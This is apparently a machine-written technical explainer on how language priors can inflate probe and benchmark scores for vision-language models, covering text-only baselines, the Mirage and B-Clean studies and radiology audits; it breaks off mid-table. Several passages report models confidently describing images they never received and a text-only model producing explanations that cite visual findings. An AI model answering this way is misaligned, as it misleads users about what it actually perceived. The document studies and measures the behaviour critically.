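# Language Priors and Blind Baselines in Probing Vision-Language Models

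## How a probe can read the question instead of the image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also receives images. Given a photograph and a question about it, the model writes an answer. To learn what the model has computed on the way to its answer, researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and predicts a chosen property, such as whether an object in the photograph is yellow. When the probe predicts well, the activations carry information about that property.

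A probe on a VLM's activations can predict well even if the model has not registered what is in the picture. The activations also carry the question, and the wording of a question often reveals much of the answer. Because most bananas are yellow, for example, a probe for yellowness can score well on questions about bananas without using the image. The score alone is not enough to tell whether this has happened.

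### From image and question to answer

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common design, which joins an image encoder to a large language model through a bridge module. A model with this design produces an answer in five steps.

1. The image encoder, a neural network with its own earlier training on pictures, converts the image into a series of vectors, roughly one for each patch of the picture.
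2. The bridge module projects these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. Often it is a feed-forward network of a few layers. Its output is a sequence of *image tokens*, each a vector of $d$ numbers.
3. The model splits the question into text tokens and looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each.
4. Image tokens and question tokens enter the decoder, a stack of $L$ layers, as one sequence. Every layer recomputes the vector at each position, and its attention mechanism mixes in information from earlier positions. The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*, written $h_\ell$ for layer $\ell$.
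5. From the last layer's hidden state at the last position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, note that Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models that recurs in this literature, treats image features during decoding exactly as it treats the vectors of words. Some models differ at step 4. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision keeps the image out of the token sequence, and its text positions fetch visual information through separate attention layers. In both designs a hidden state late in the question can hold material from the picture and from the words. (Which positions have received what depends on the order of the tokens, a matter for the choice of where to read.)

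*Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) shows how thoroughly image and question information mix inside a VLM. In one experiment, the upper layers of a frozen VLM had to answer using only hidden states from an intermediate layer. Accuracy was 75.9% with the states of all tokens and 75.4% with those of the question tokens alone, so nearly everything the upper layers needed from the image had already moved into the question positions. When the question tokens' states came from a run without the image, accuracy fell to 35.6%. A probe trained on such a question token can therefore use information from either the image or the question, and its training doesn't specify which.

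### What a probe computes

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines the method formally. A model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an answer and produces intermediate representations $f_\ell(x)$. The probe $g$ is a second classifier that maps $f_\ell(x)$ to a property $z$ the researcher chooses. The researcher trains $g$ on examples labelled with $z$, leaves $f$ unchanged, and reports how well $g$ does on unseen examples.

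For a yes/no property the usual choice is logistic regression on one hidden state:

$$P(y = 1 \mid h_\ell) = \sigma(w^\top h_\ell + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here $y$ is the label, $w$ is a vector of $d$ learned weights and $b$ is a learned constant. Training searches for one direction in hidden-state space along which examples labelled "yes" lie further out than examples labelled "no". Any such direction lowers the training loss, so if the nouns in the questions correlate with the labels, the probe can use a direction that separates the nouns instead of one that represents colour.

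Belinkov stresses that a probe's score depends on the probe and the probing data as well as the model. For a VLM, the probing data include the questions, so the questions can also affect the score.

### The language prior

The *language prior* is the probability of an answer given only the text of the question, $p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026), a study of how VLMs choose their output words, writes it as $p(y \mid x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the text input. Part of the prior comes from knowledge of the world, such as the fact that lemons tend to be yellow. The rest comes from patterns in the dataset. If most of its "Is there a dog?" questions are about pictures with dogs in them, the question predicts "yes".

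The term "language prior" can refer to how often each answer occurs for a given question in a particular dataset, or to the probabilities the model assigns to each answer when it has only the text. The probe learns from the dataset's labels, so the dataset's frequencies determine how much it can gain from the question. The model's text-only probabilities matter for what the model answers.

Why can a probe pick up the prior from any hidden state that has received the question? Suppose that the question can still be worked out from the hidden state. Then whatever rule predicts the label from the question can also run on the hidden state: first recover the question, then apply the rule. The best possible probe on the state $H$ is therefore at least as good as the best possible classifier on the question $Q$. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells about another,

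$$I(Y; H) \geq I(Y; Q).$$

The image does not appear in this argument.

Good evidence supports the supposition, at least in text-only models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different last-token hidden states in standard decoder-only language models, and that ordinary training preserves this property. They also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike. They leave multimodal models as an open problem, and their theorem does not guarantee that a *linear* probe can extract the information.

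A probe seldom needs the whole question. If the label depends on which of ten nouns the question contains, the probe only has to separate the five nouns that go with one label from the five that go with the other. In nine or more dimensions, a flat boundary can split ten points in general position into any two groups, and hidden states have thousands of dimensions. If the hidden states for each noun are clustered tightly enough, a linear probe will find such a boundary.

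*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) gives an example of visual-sounding labels that probes can predict without an image. Its researchers trained probes on Qwen2.5-VL to predict how concrete a word is and how readily it evokes a mental image. With no image in the input, the probes improved from layer to layer and then levelled off. Their performance across layers was nearly the same with a white image or random noise, and worse with real photographs.

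### An example with ten objects

A small invented dataset shows the size of the problem. The question is always "Is the X yellow?", where X is one of ten objects, and there are 100 images of each object. Five of the objects are yellow in 80 of their images, and the other five are yellow in 20 of theirs.

| Objects | Images | Yellow | Not yellow | Answer from the noun | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
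| Banana, lemon, sunflower, rubber duck, school bus | 500 | 400 | 100 | yes | 400 |
| Apple, car, chair, mug, umbrella | 500 | 100 | 400 | no | 400 |
| All ten | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | | 800 |

Overall, half of the labels are "yes" and half are "no", so the dataset passes a check for class balance, and a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%. But a lookup table with one entry for each of the ten nouns scores 80% without any image. Its AUROC, the probability that a random yellow example ranks above a random non-yellow one (counting ties as half), is also 0.80.

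Suppose a researcher trains a probe on hidden states from this dataset and gets 80%. That is 30 points above the 50% baseline, but the noun alone is enough to reach 80%. The probe may have used no visual information, or it may have read colour and made a mistake one time in five. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the errors differ. A probe that relies on the noun is wrong on all 200 atypical images, the green bananas and yellow mugs, and right on the other 800. A probe that reads colour with errors spread evenly gets about 160 of the atypical images right. Splitting the images at random into training and test sets does not prevent a probe from relying on the noun, since every noun appears in both sets.

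Published work has met the same confound. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked questions about 500 film clips. Half of the questions contained a false detail, for example describing a man in a maroon shirt as wearing a blue one. Probes on the last token's hidden state distinguished questions with a false visual detail from correct ones with 83% to 86% accuracy for six of the eight models. A classifier trained on weighted word counts from the questions alone reached 73.4%. Two thirds of the examples in this test were correct questions, so always guessing "correct" would score about 67%. The probes beat that baseline by 16 to 19 points, but roughly 7 of those points required no video. The text may account for even more of the gain, because word counts are a crude way to represent a sentence and the model's own representation of the text could predict more.

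### Three claims that need different evidence

Studies of VLMs tend to conflate three claims, although each can be true when another is false. The claims are that a hidden state contains visual information, that the model uses this information to answer, and that the model's answers can be predicted without the image.

To show that a state *contains* visual information, a probe has to predict something that can't be predicted from the question alone. In the yellow-object data, this means telling yellow bananas from green ones when the question is the same for both. Decoding is the right evidence for this claim, provided that the probe is compared with a text-only baseline, and the test doesn't require the model's own answer.

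To show that the model *uses* the information, a researcher has to intervene and check whether the answer changes. If replacing a yellow banana with a green one under the same question changes the answer from "yes" to "no", the image affects the answer, but the model may not be using the direction that the probe found. To test that, the researcher has to alter the hidden state itself, for example by removing that direction, and measure the effect on the answer.

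Results of such interventions are mixed. Belinkov's review describes one study in which using a probe to adjust a language model's hidden states improved its handling of subject-verb agreement, and another in which removing properties that probes could decode well did not always hurt the model's predictions much. Models also encode properties they don't need. In experiments with synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that probes could decode a property well above chance even when it was distributed as random noise with respect to the model's task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that this can happen because a state may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads.

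VLMs can encode much more visual information than they use in their answers. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined cases where Qwen models answered a counting question with the familiar number even though the picture contradicted it. In 49.8% of these cases for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one, a probe at some intermediate layer assigned more than half of its probability to the true count. Likewise, seven of the eight models that Nguyen and colleagues probed rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual details when they had to answer.

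The claim that answers are *predictable without the image* is about behaviour, so testing it requires no access to hidden states. The direct test is to remove the image and check whether the model still gives the same answers. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) treats this as the cleanest probe of a model's language prior, though one of its models, Molmo-7B-D, returned nothing without an image, so the researchers had to give it a uniform grey picture instead. Another test is to train a text classifier to predict the model's answers. It must be trained on what the model said, whether right or wrong, because a classifier trained on the correct labels would only show how predictable the dataset is from text.

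The noun lookup can predict most of a model's answers even when the model uses the picture. A model that judged the colour correctly in all 1,000 pictures would say "yes" to 80 of the 100 bananas and "no" to 80 of the 100 mugs, so the lookup would predict 80% of its answers. The lookup would predict every answer from a model that followed only the noun, but that model's hidden states might still contain the colour.

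### Why training permits reliance on the text

One might expect training to remove the problem, since a model that looks at the picture answers better. How much better depends on the questions. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out the difference exactly. Let $A$ be the answer, $Q$ the question and $V$ the image. Training minimises the average of $-\log p_\theta(A \mid Q, V)$, the usual penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. The lowest value that any model can reach is the uncertainty that remains once question and image are known, the conditional entropy $H(A \mid Q, V)$. A model whose output does not depend on the image can do no better than to reproduce the language prior, and its loss is then $H(A \mid Q)$. The gap between them is

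$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

the information that the image adds about the answer when the question is already known. Where the question nearly determines the answer, the gap is close to zero, and the training loss barely distinguishes a model that reads the image from one that does not.

Suppose the picture always settles the colour in the yellow-object data. A model that knows neither the noun nor the picture then has a loss of 1 bit per question. Knowing the noun lowers the loss to 0.72 bits, and the picture removes the rest, so training still strongly favours using the picture. If one object were yellow in 98 of its 100 images and the other in 2, instead of 80 and 20, the noun alone would lower the loss to 0.14 bits, and using the picture could reduce it only by that remaining amount.

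The result concerns the best achievable loss, and Ahmed and colleagues say it does not show that training ends up at the image-blind model. They do give a reason to expect training to favor that model. The language model has already been trained extensively on text, so the text route starts close to its optimum and leaves the visual route little error to learn from. The equation does not prove this argument about how training proceeds.

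They also point out that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't constrain how the model responds to them. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on only correctly matched images and questions, its accuracy on real images rose from 49.0% to 56.2%. On blank and wrong images, the share of responses that treated the picture as if it supported the question rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Some of that increase probably occurred because every training example had an answer, so the model learned not to decline. The higher accuracy on real images suggests that the model still used them.

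## How many visual questions can be answered without the image

Anyone planning a probing study needs to know how many questions have a strong language prior. Researchers usually measure this by running models on a benchmark without its images and counting the correct answers. The results vary widely. Frontier models keep most of their accuracy on some benchmarks but mostly decline to answer on one set of school mathematics problems. Much of the variation comes from differences in how audits word their prompts, treat lucky guesses and combine the results of several models.

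### Early attempts to make the image matter

In *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2017), Goyal, Khot and colleagues showed that the answers in the first large dataset for visual question answering (VQA) could often be guessed from the wording of the question, because some answers were much more frequent than others for a given type of question. To counter this, they built VQA-v2 by adding complementary images. For a question about one image, they collected a similar image to which the same question had a different answer. A model that ignores the image and always answers a question the same way can be right about at most one image in such a pair.

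By 2024, benchmark builders were using text-only language models to find and remove questions that could be answered without the image. Chen and colleagues did this for MMStar, and Yue and colleagues did it for MMMU-Pro, a harder version of a test of college-level knowledge. This method removes only the questions that the filtering models can answer. Later models may be able to answer some of the remaining questions without the image, because they know more and their training data may include the benchmark itself.

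### Frontier models without their images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested how well such benchmarks hold up. They ran GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the visual input. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME cover general and academic material, VQA-RAD covers radiology, MicroVQA microscopy, and MedXpertQA-MM medicine at expert level. When they removed the images they left the prompts as they were, so the text still referred to an image and still demanded an answer. They then computed a ratio for each pair of model and benchmark:

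$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averaged by benchmark, the share they kept ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top.

Asadi and colleagues call an answer that describes or relies on an image the model never received a *mirage*. To measure how often this happens, they wrote 200 open-ended questions about images in 20 categories and sent them with no image attached. Every frontier model they tested gave a confident answer more than 60% of the time on average. Adding an ordinary evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. GPT-5, which judged the responses, only checked whether they mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, so a bare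 answer such as "kidney tissue" counts as a mirage even though it describes no image.

A mirage score also includes answers that are right by chance. The VQA-RAD test split has 430 yes/no questions, and random guessing would get about half of them right. If a model scores 75% with images, guessing randomly without them would give it a mirage score of 67%. If "no" is the more common label, always answering "no" would produce a higher score. High mirage scores on VQA-RAD are therefore weak evidence that its questions contain textual clues, unless the researcher corrects for chance.

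Luck explains much less on benchmarks with more options. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions (43.8%) correctly without images, against 61.5% with them. Its mirage score is therefore 71%, whereas random guessing among five options would be right 20% of the time and give a score of 33%. The MMMU-Pro results are even more striking, because the benchmark's builders had already removed questions that text-only models could solve. Guessing among its four options would succeed 25% of the time, yet the three models for which the paper gives counts got 45% to 50% right without images.

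Asadi and colleagues' counts do not fit their claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the further accuracy that images added. Gemini-3-Pro got 32.1% of MicroVQA right without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM it went from 37.9% to 77.8%, a gain of 39.9 points. The counts come from a filtering experiment that may have used separate runs, which could explain the mismatch. On all three benchmarks that have counts, the model that scored highest of the three with images scored lowest without them, so a high score with images need not come from a strong prior.

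### Silent removal and the instruction to guess

Before *Mirage*, researchers who wanted to find questions that need no image often told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. MicroVQA, for example, used this approach to remove language shortcuts. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 under two conditions. In one, they removed the images without comment. In the other, they also told the model that the image was missing and asked for its best guess and a reason.

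Accuracy on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro was lower with the instruction to guess than with silent removal of the image. Across MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, silent removal gave the higher score in 23, the instruction gave the higher score in 5, and the two tied in 2. If the procedures were equally good and subjects varied independently, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand comparisons.

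Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two regimes, reasoning cautiously from the question's text when told to guess and also drawing on hidden patterns in the benchmark when left to assume that an image exists. The experiment gives stronger evidence for the difference in scores than for this explanation. It tested only one model, and the instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, so it changed more than the model's knowledge that the image was missing. The researchers did not examine the model's internal states, and they describe their explanation of the mechanism as inferential.

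A separate test suggests that models use patterns specific to a benchmark. Gemini-3-Pro scored higher without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the dataset. Since the name gives no information about any individual picture, it can help only if the model has learned something about the dataset, either its general style or the test questions themselves. The prompts for the main experiment named the dataset for at least four of the six benchmarks, so the reported scores include any help from the name.

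Researchers who tell a model to guess can underestimate how much the text reveals about the answer. The model may get a question wrong when told to guess, yet get it right when the prompt doesn't mention that the image is missing.

### A text-only model trained on chest X-ray questions

The most direct evidence of hidden patterns comes from a model that could not have used an image. ReXVQA contains about 696,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public training questions without the X-rays. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to include the questions.

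On a private test set, this "super-guesser" outperformed all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Its explanations, which included visual findings, were comparable to the reference explanations and sometimes indistinguishable from them.

The small model was trained on 100,000 examples of how ReXVQA words its questions, which wrong options it offers and which answers tend to be right, and the test questions came from the same source. The radiologists and the frontier models had no such preparation, so the comparison is uneven and does not mean that the small model knows more radiology than a radiologist. The result shows that the text of ReXVQA contains enough regularities for a model trained on labelled examples to achieve a top score.

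The radiologists' disadvantage depends heavily on the questions. In a different chest X-ray test, reported in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists read 200 cases split evenly between the two answers and scored 86.0% and 82.0%. The eight AI systems in that audit scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

### What the B-Clean filter removes

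Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for repairing existing benchmarks. Each model being compared first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researcher then deletes every question that any of the models got right and scores all the models, with images, on the remaining questions. Before scoring, the researcher can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the deleted questions, then delete any remaining questions that model gets right. Asadi and colleagues skipped this optional step in their published experiment.

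With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro as the candidates, B-Clean deleted about three quarters of each benchmark. It is tempting to conclude that three quarters of the questions need no image, but the procedure would delete a large share of *any* multiple-choice benchmark. Suppose that three models guess uniformly and independently among $N$ options. The chance that at least one of them is right is

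$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^3,$$

which is 49% for five options and 58% for four, with no textual clue at all.

The reported counts allow a closer check. If the three models have accuracies $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ without images, and their successes are independent, the filter should delete a fraction $1-(1-a_1)(1-a_2)(1-a_3)$ of the questions. The last two columns below are not in the paper but were calculated from its counts and its description of the options.

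| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 blind | Gemini-2.5-Pro blind | Gemini-3-Pro blind | Deleted | Expected if independent | Expected from uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 43.8% | 44.9% | 32.1% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 48.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 49.2% | 37.9% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 48.8% |
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 49.6% | 44.6% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 57.8% |

On all three benchmarks, the filter deleted fewer questions than it would have if the models' correct answers were independent, so the models tended to get the same questions right. Shared textual clues or shared memorization of the test set would produce this overlap. The overlap is slight on MicroVQA. The models beat random guessing there, but when one model got a question right, the others were hardly more likely to get it right too. Most of the deleted MicroVQA questions were therefore not ones that every model could solve from the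 text, and the filter deleted some because of a lucky guess by one of the three models.

The scores with images changed as follows.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

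GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. It answered 37 of 240 questions correctly, whereas random guessing would average 48 and would do this badly about one time in twenty. If some questions have fewer than five options, guessing would do better and the shortfall would be larger. A model that had only lost its textual clues should do no worse than chance.

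A score can fall that low because B-Clean keeps a question only if every model answered it incorrectly without the image. When a model cannot read the picture and falls back on its text-based answer, that answer is therefore always wrong. A model that ignored images and always gave the same answer to the same question would score exactly 0% on its filtered benchmark. The drop from 61.5% to 15.4% thus reflects both the loss of real textual clues and a penalty created by the filter. Asadi and colleagues warn that the filtered scores are not absolute measures and serve only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

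The reported ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but the differences are so small that they could easily come from chance. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro moved ahead of GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions out of 428. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini-2.5-Pro by 2.0 points, or about ten questions out of 514.

### How other audits count

The more models an audit combines, the more likely it is that at least one will guess correctly. DatologyAI's *DatBench* (2026) tested 27 vision-language models with 1 to 10 billion parameters on 33 datasets, giving them only the text. If 27 models guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.96% of the time, so a rule like B-Clean's would delete nearly every such question. *DatBench* therefore set a threshold for each dataset, which was the number of models that had to answer a question correctly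 before it was discarded. The threshold was one model for free-text answers, where a lucky guess is unlikely, and higher for multiple-choice questions and for counting tasks where most answers are small numbers.

By this method, more than 70% of the questions in VQA-v2 were answerable from text, despite the complementary images. Those images limit the accuracy of any single model that ignores the picture, but one blind model may answer "yes" and another "no" to the same question, making each right about one image of the pair. The 70% is the share of questions that enough models in a large group could answer, so no individual model need have had a blind accuracy that high.

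*DatBench* gives examples of questions that models can answer from the text alone, for different reasons. Some ask for general knowledge, such as how many developmental stages a mosquito goes through. Others have a stereotyped answer, as when a model answers "white" to a question about the colour of a toilet. Still others contain everything needed to solve them, such as counting how often the digit 2 occurs in the numbers from 1 to 30. The toilet question poses the same problem for a probing study as the yellow bananas.

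Part of a multiple-choice score comes from guessing and eliminating unlikely options, which a model can do without the image. The DatologyAI team asked models to write their answers to AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, instead of choosing from a list. Average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%, even though the models could still see the images.

### Newer models and missing images

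Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, report blind scores for models released since mid-2026. Their benchmark has 1,116 questions about experimental evidence, such as spectra, gels and microscope images, from chemistry, biology and materials science. They removed or revised questions that could be solved from the text alone, then tested 28 models with and without the images.

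Removing the images lowered every model's accuracy, by 14.5 points on average, from 35.5% (11,102 of 31,248 answers correct) to 21.0% (6,570). The models therefore kept 59% of their accuracy, even though the questions had passed a check for needing the image. For ten of the models, the two runs also differed in details such as the formatting of options. For the 18 models whose inputs otherwise matched, the average drop was about 16.7 points.

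Only 9.2% of the text-only responses pointed out that the image was missing and withheld an answer. Claude Opus 5 never did this, while Grok 4.7 did in 51.2% of its responses. These refusals count as wrong answers, so a model that often refuses can have a low blind score even if it could have answered many of the questions from the text. The last column below, derived from the published rates, removes this effect by dividing a model's correct answers by the number of questions on which it did not cite the missing image.

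| Model | With images | Text only | Cited the missing image | Text only, without those responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 19.2% | 48.5% | 37% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% | 27% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 22% |

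GPT-6 Astra looks far less dependent on text than Gemini 4 Argon if one compares their text-only scores. On the questions it was willing to answer, though, it was right more often. It may have chosen the easier ones, so 38% is no estimate of what it would score if it answered everything, but 19.9% is probably too low. (Claude Opus 5.5's score with images has a similar flaw, since the model refused 500 of the questions and each refusal counted as an error.)

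The rate of refusal can be much higher. Croteau and Heffernan, in *Seeing Is Solving*, tested six models, including o3, GPT-4o and Grok 4, on middle-school mathematics. From 541 problems with figures, they kept the 376 whose figures held information that a solver needs and cannot get from the text. Every model tried each problem three times with the figure and three times without it. With figures, the best models had accuracies in the mid-50s. Without them, the models overwhelmingly refused to answer and were rarely right.

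These problems differ from the others in how the researchers chose them. If a triangle's side lengths appear only in the drawing, a model given only the text has nothing to calculate with and no typical answer to fall back on. A question about a microscope image, by contrast, may describe the experiment in detail and offer five plausible conclusions. The prompts may also affect how often models answer. Asadi and colleagues required the model to pick an option, and the prompt in Han and colleagues' study also asked for an answer. None of the studies varied the questions and the prompts separately, so they cannot show how much each contributed. Together they show that no single figure describes how often models answer without the image.

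### High blind scores in models that use the image

A model that keeps many of its correct answers without the image may still use the image when it has one. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this on chest radiographs by changing the image but not the question. They asked 2,548 yes/no questions, mostly about whether a particular finding was present. For the questions about findings, they also replaced each radiograph with another patient's, which had either the same label for that finding or the opposite one.

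Qwen3-VL-32B's answers depended partly on the content of the radiograph. The model changed 48.4% of its correct answers when it received a radiograph with the opposite label, but only 25.7% when it received another patient's radiograph with the same label. With no radiograph, it kept 64.3% of its correct answers. By the reasoning behind the mirage score, this would suggest that it relies mostly on text. It kept so many because there are only two possible answers, and its default without an image, usually "no", was often correct.

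LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question whatever the radiograph showed, and still scored 47.9%. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 13.6% of its answers when the label stayed the same and 15.0% when it was reversed, so its changes did not follow the finding. On the full set of questions, both models scored lower than MedGemma-27B-text, a medical language model that received only the text and scored 55.3%.

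MedGemma-27B-text got its best result because of how the dataset was built. On the 452 questions for which radiologists had marked the location of a finding, the finding was always present, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. The text model tends to answer "yes", and it scored 91.8%, 4.5 points more than the best multimodal model on the questions both answered. On questions with equal numbers of healthy and affected cases for each finding, it had no advantage.

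### Why a probe needs a stronger comparison

Unlike a probe, MedGemma-27B-text was not trained on the audit's questions and answers. One can work out from the published label counts what a probe could learn from the text alone.

The audit contains three kinds of question. For questions about a named finding, the answer is "yes" 1,102 times and "no" 650 times. For the 100 questions about whether there is any acute abnormality, the answer is always "no" because every patient is healthy. The remaining 696 questions are about whether a sentence from a report describes the radiograph, and the answer is "no" in 576 of them because the sentence usually contains an inserted error. Answering "yes" to every question about a named finding and "no" to everything else requires no medical knowledge and no image, and it gets 1,778 of the 2,548 questions right, or 69.8%. The best multimodal model in the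 audit, Gemma-4-26B, scored 68.8%.

Because overall accuracy is misleading here, Lotfinia and colleagues use 1,976 questions whose correct answer depends on the radiograph for their main comparison. They also report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, so a constant answer scores 50%. By this measure, MedGemma-27B-text gets 53.0%, Gemma-4-26B gets 63.4%, and the simple rule gets 65.3%. The rule is right on 650 of the 770 "yes" cases and 556 of the 1,206 "no" cases, because the type of question still predicts the label. This does not affect the audit's conclusion that some models use the image, which rests on the swapped radiographs. But a researcher who trained a probe on these questions and compared it with MedGemma-27B-text could conclude that the probe recognized disease when it had only recognized three question types.

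The same thing happened on a larger scale with ReXVQA, where a small language model scored highest after training on 100,000 labelled examples. A fair text-only baseline for a probe is therefore a classifier trained on the probe's own labels and training examples.

Filtering out the questions that a blind model gets right is no substitute, and it can make the problem worse. In the yellow-object dataset from the previous section, the noun alone predicts 800 of the 1,000 labels. Suppose a blind model answers "yes" for the five objects that are usually yellow and "no" for the other five, and the researcher deletes every question it gets right. That leaves 100 images of typically yellow objects, such as bananas and lemons, that are not yellow, and 100 images of the other objects, such as mugs and chairs, that are. The blind model scores 0% on these, but a probe trained on them can learn that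 "banana" means "no" and "mug" means "yes", and so reach 100% accuracy from the noun alone, up from 80% before filtering.

The effect is weaker with five options, because ruling out one wrong answer still leaves four. But if three blind models gave three different wrong answers, only two options remain, and a text classifier that can predict those wrong answers has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

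## Running and scoring a model without its image

A classifier trained on the questions measures how much the text reveals about a dataset's labels. To learn what a VLM answers from the text alone, a researcher has to run it without the image. Researchers can do this in several ways, and the same model can score differently under each. The score also depends on how the researcher treats lucky guesses and refusals.

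### Ways to take the image away

The common methods differ in what they leave in the input.

| Method | Image tokens and their positions | Sign that an image is present | Plausible content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit the image | gone | only if the prompt mentions one | none |
| Black, white or grey field | kept | kept | none |
| Random noise | kept | kept | none |
| Another item's image | kept | kept | plausible, but from the wrong picture |
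| Scrambled image tokens | kept, with contents in the wrong places | kept | pieces of the right picture |
| Blur | kept | kept | coarse version of the right picture |

Omitting the image comes closest to the definition of the language prior, because the model receives only the question. A high score shows that the text is enough for that model. A low score is harder to interpret, since the model may not know the answer or may have noticed the missing image and declined to answer. Omitting the image also shortens the input by hundreds or thousands of tokens, which changes the positions of any words that would have followed it. The wording of the prompt can also affect the score. GPT-5.1 scored higher when Asadi and colleagues removed the image silently than when they told it to guess.

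Replacing the image with a black, white or grey field of the same dimensions keeps the number of image tokens the same (Qwen2.5-VL, for example, produces more tokens for a larger image). This makes the field a good control for input length and the presence of an image. But a model can still describe the field accurately. If asked whether a white field contains a dog, a model that uses the image will answer "no", which is the correct label for every item whose original photograph had no dog. If the question is about the colour of a pavement, a model can get the usual answer from a grey field. The score therefore mixes the language prior with accurate descriptions of the blank image. Random noise avoids the uniform colour, but it is unlike almost anything in the image encoder's training data, so its effect on the answer is hard to predict.

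Replacing an item's image with one from another item keeps the input looking normal and tests whether the answer depends on the particular picture. Accuracy is a poor measure of this because the replacement can have the same correct answer as the original. Suppose each banana photograph in the yellow-object dataset is replaced with another banana photograph chosen at random. A model that identifies colour perfectly will give the colour in the new picture, which matches the old label 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The share of answers that change is a better measure of dependence on the picture. It would be 32% for this model and zero for one that uses only the noun.

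Scrambling the image tokens destroys the layout but keeps every vector. Questions about location become difficult, but the model may still easily tell whether something is yellow, so it may have used the picture even if accuracy doesn't fall. Blurring keeps the layout and average colours but removes detail. A blurred banana is still yellow, so removing the colour would test questions about yellow objects better than blurring.

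A researcher with access to the model's internals can instead leave the image tokens in place and stop other tokens from attending to them. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Commit*, did this with multimodal diffusion models, which fill in many words of an answer in parallel over repeated steps. For each candidate word $v$ they computed

$$g(v) = \log p_{\text{image}}(v) - \log p_{\text{blocked}}(v),$$

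which is positive if access to the image makes the word more likely. On 60 prompts, 87.5% of the candidates with a probability above 0.9 had a gain of zero or less. Hu and colleagues attribute these words to the language prior, but the words already written stayed in the context during the comparison. A model that has looked at the picture and written "a bunch of yellow" can predict "bananas" without looking again. Consistent with this, 57.4% of the candidates with a gain above 0.5 came in the first fifth of the steps. The method also works only if the block covers the question's tokens, which can otherwise collect image content and pass it on.

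### How much the choice of method matters

In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, five VLMs rated how concrete 2,082 words are on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating is about the word alone, so an image without relevant content should make no difference. The table gives each model's root mean square error against human ratings.

| Model | No image | White field | Noise | Another word's image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
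| Gemma 3 | 0.745 | 0.933 | 1.187 | 1.511 |
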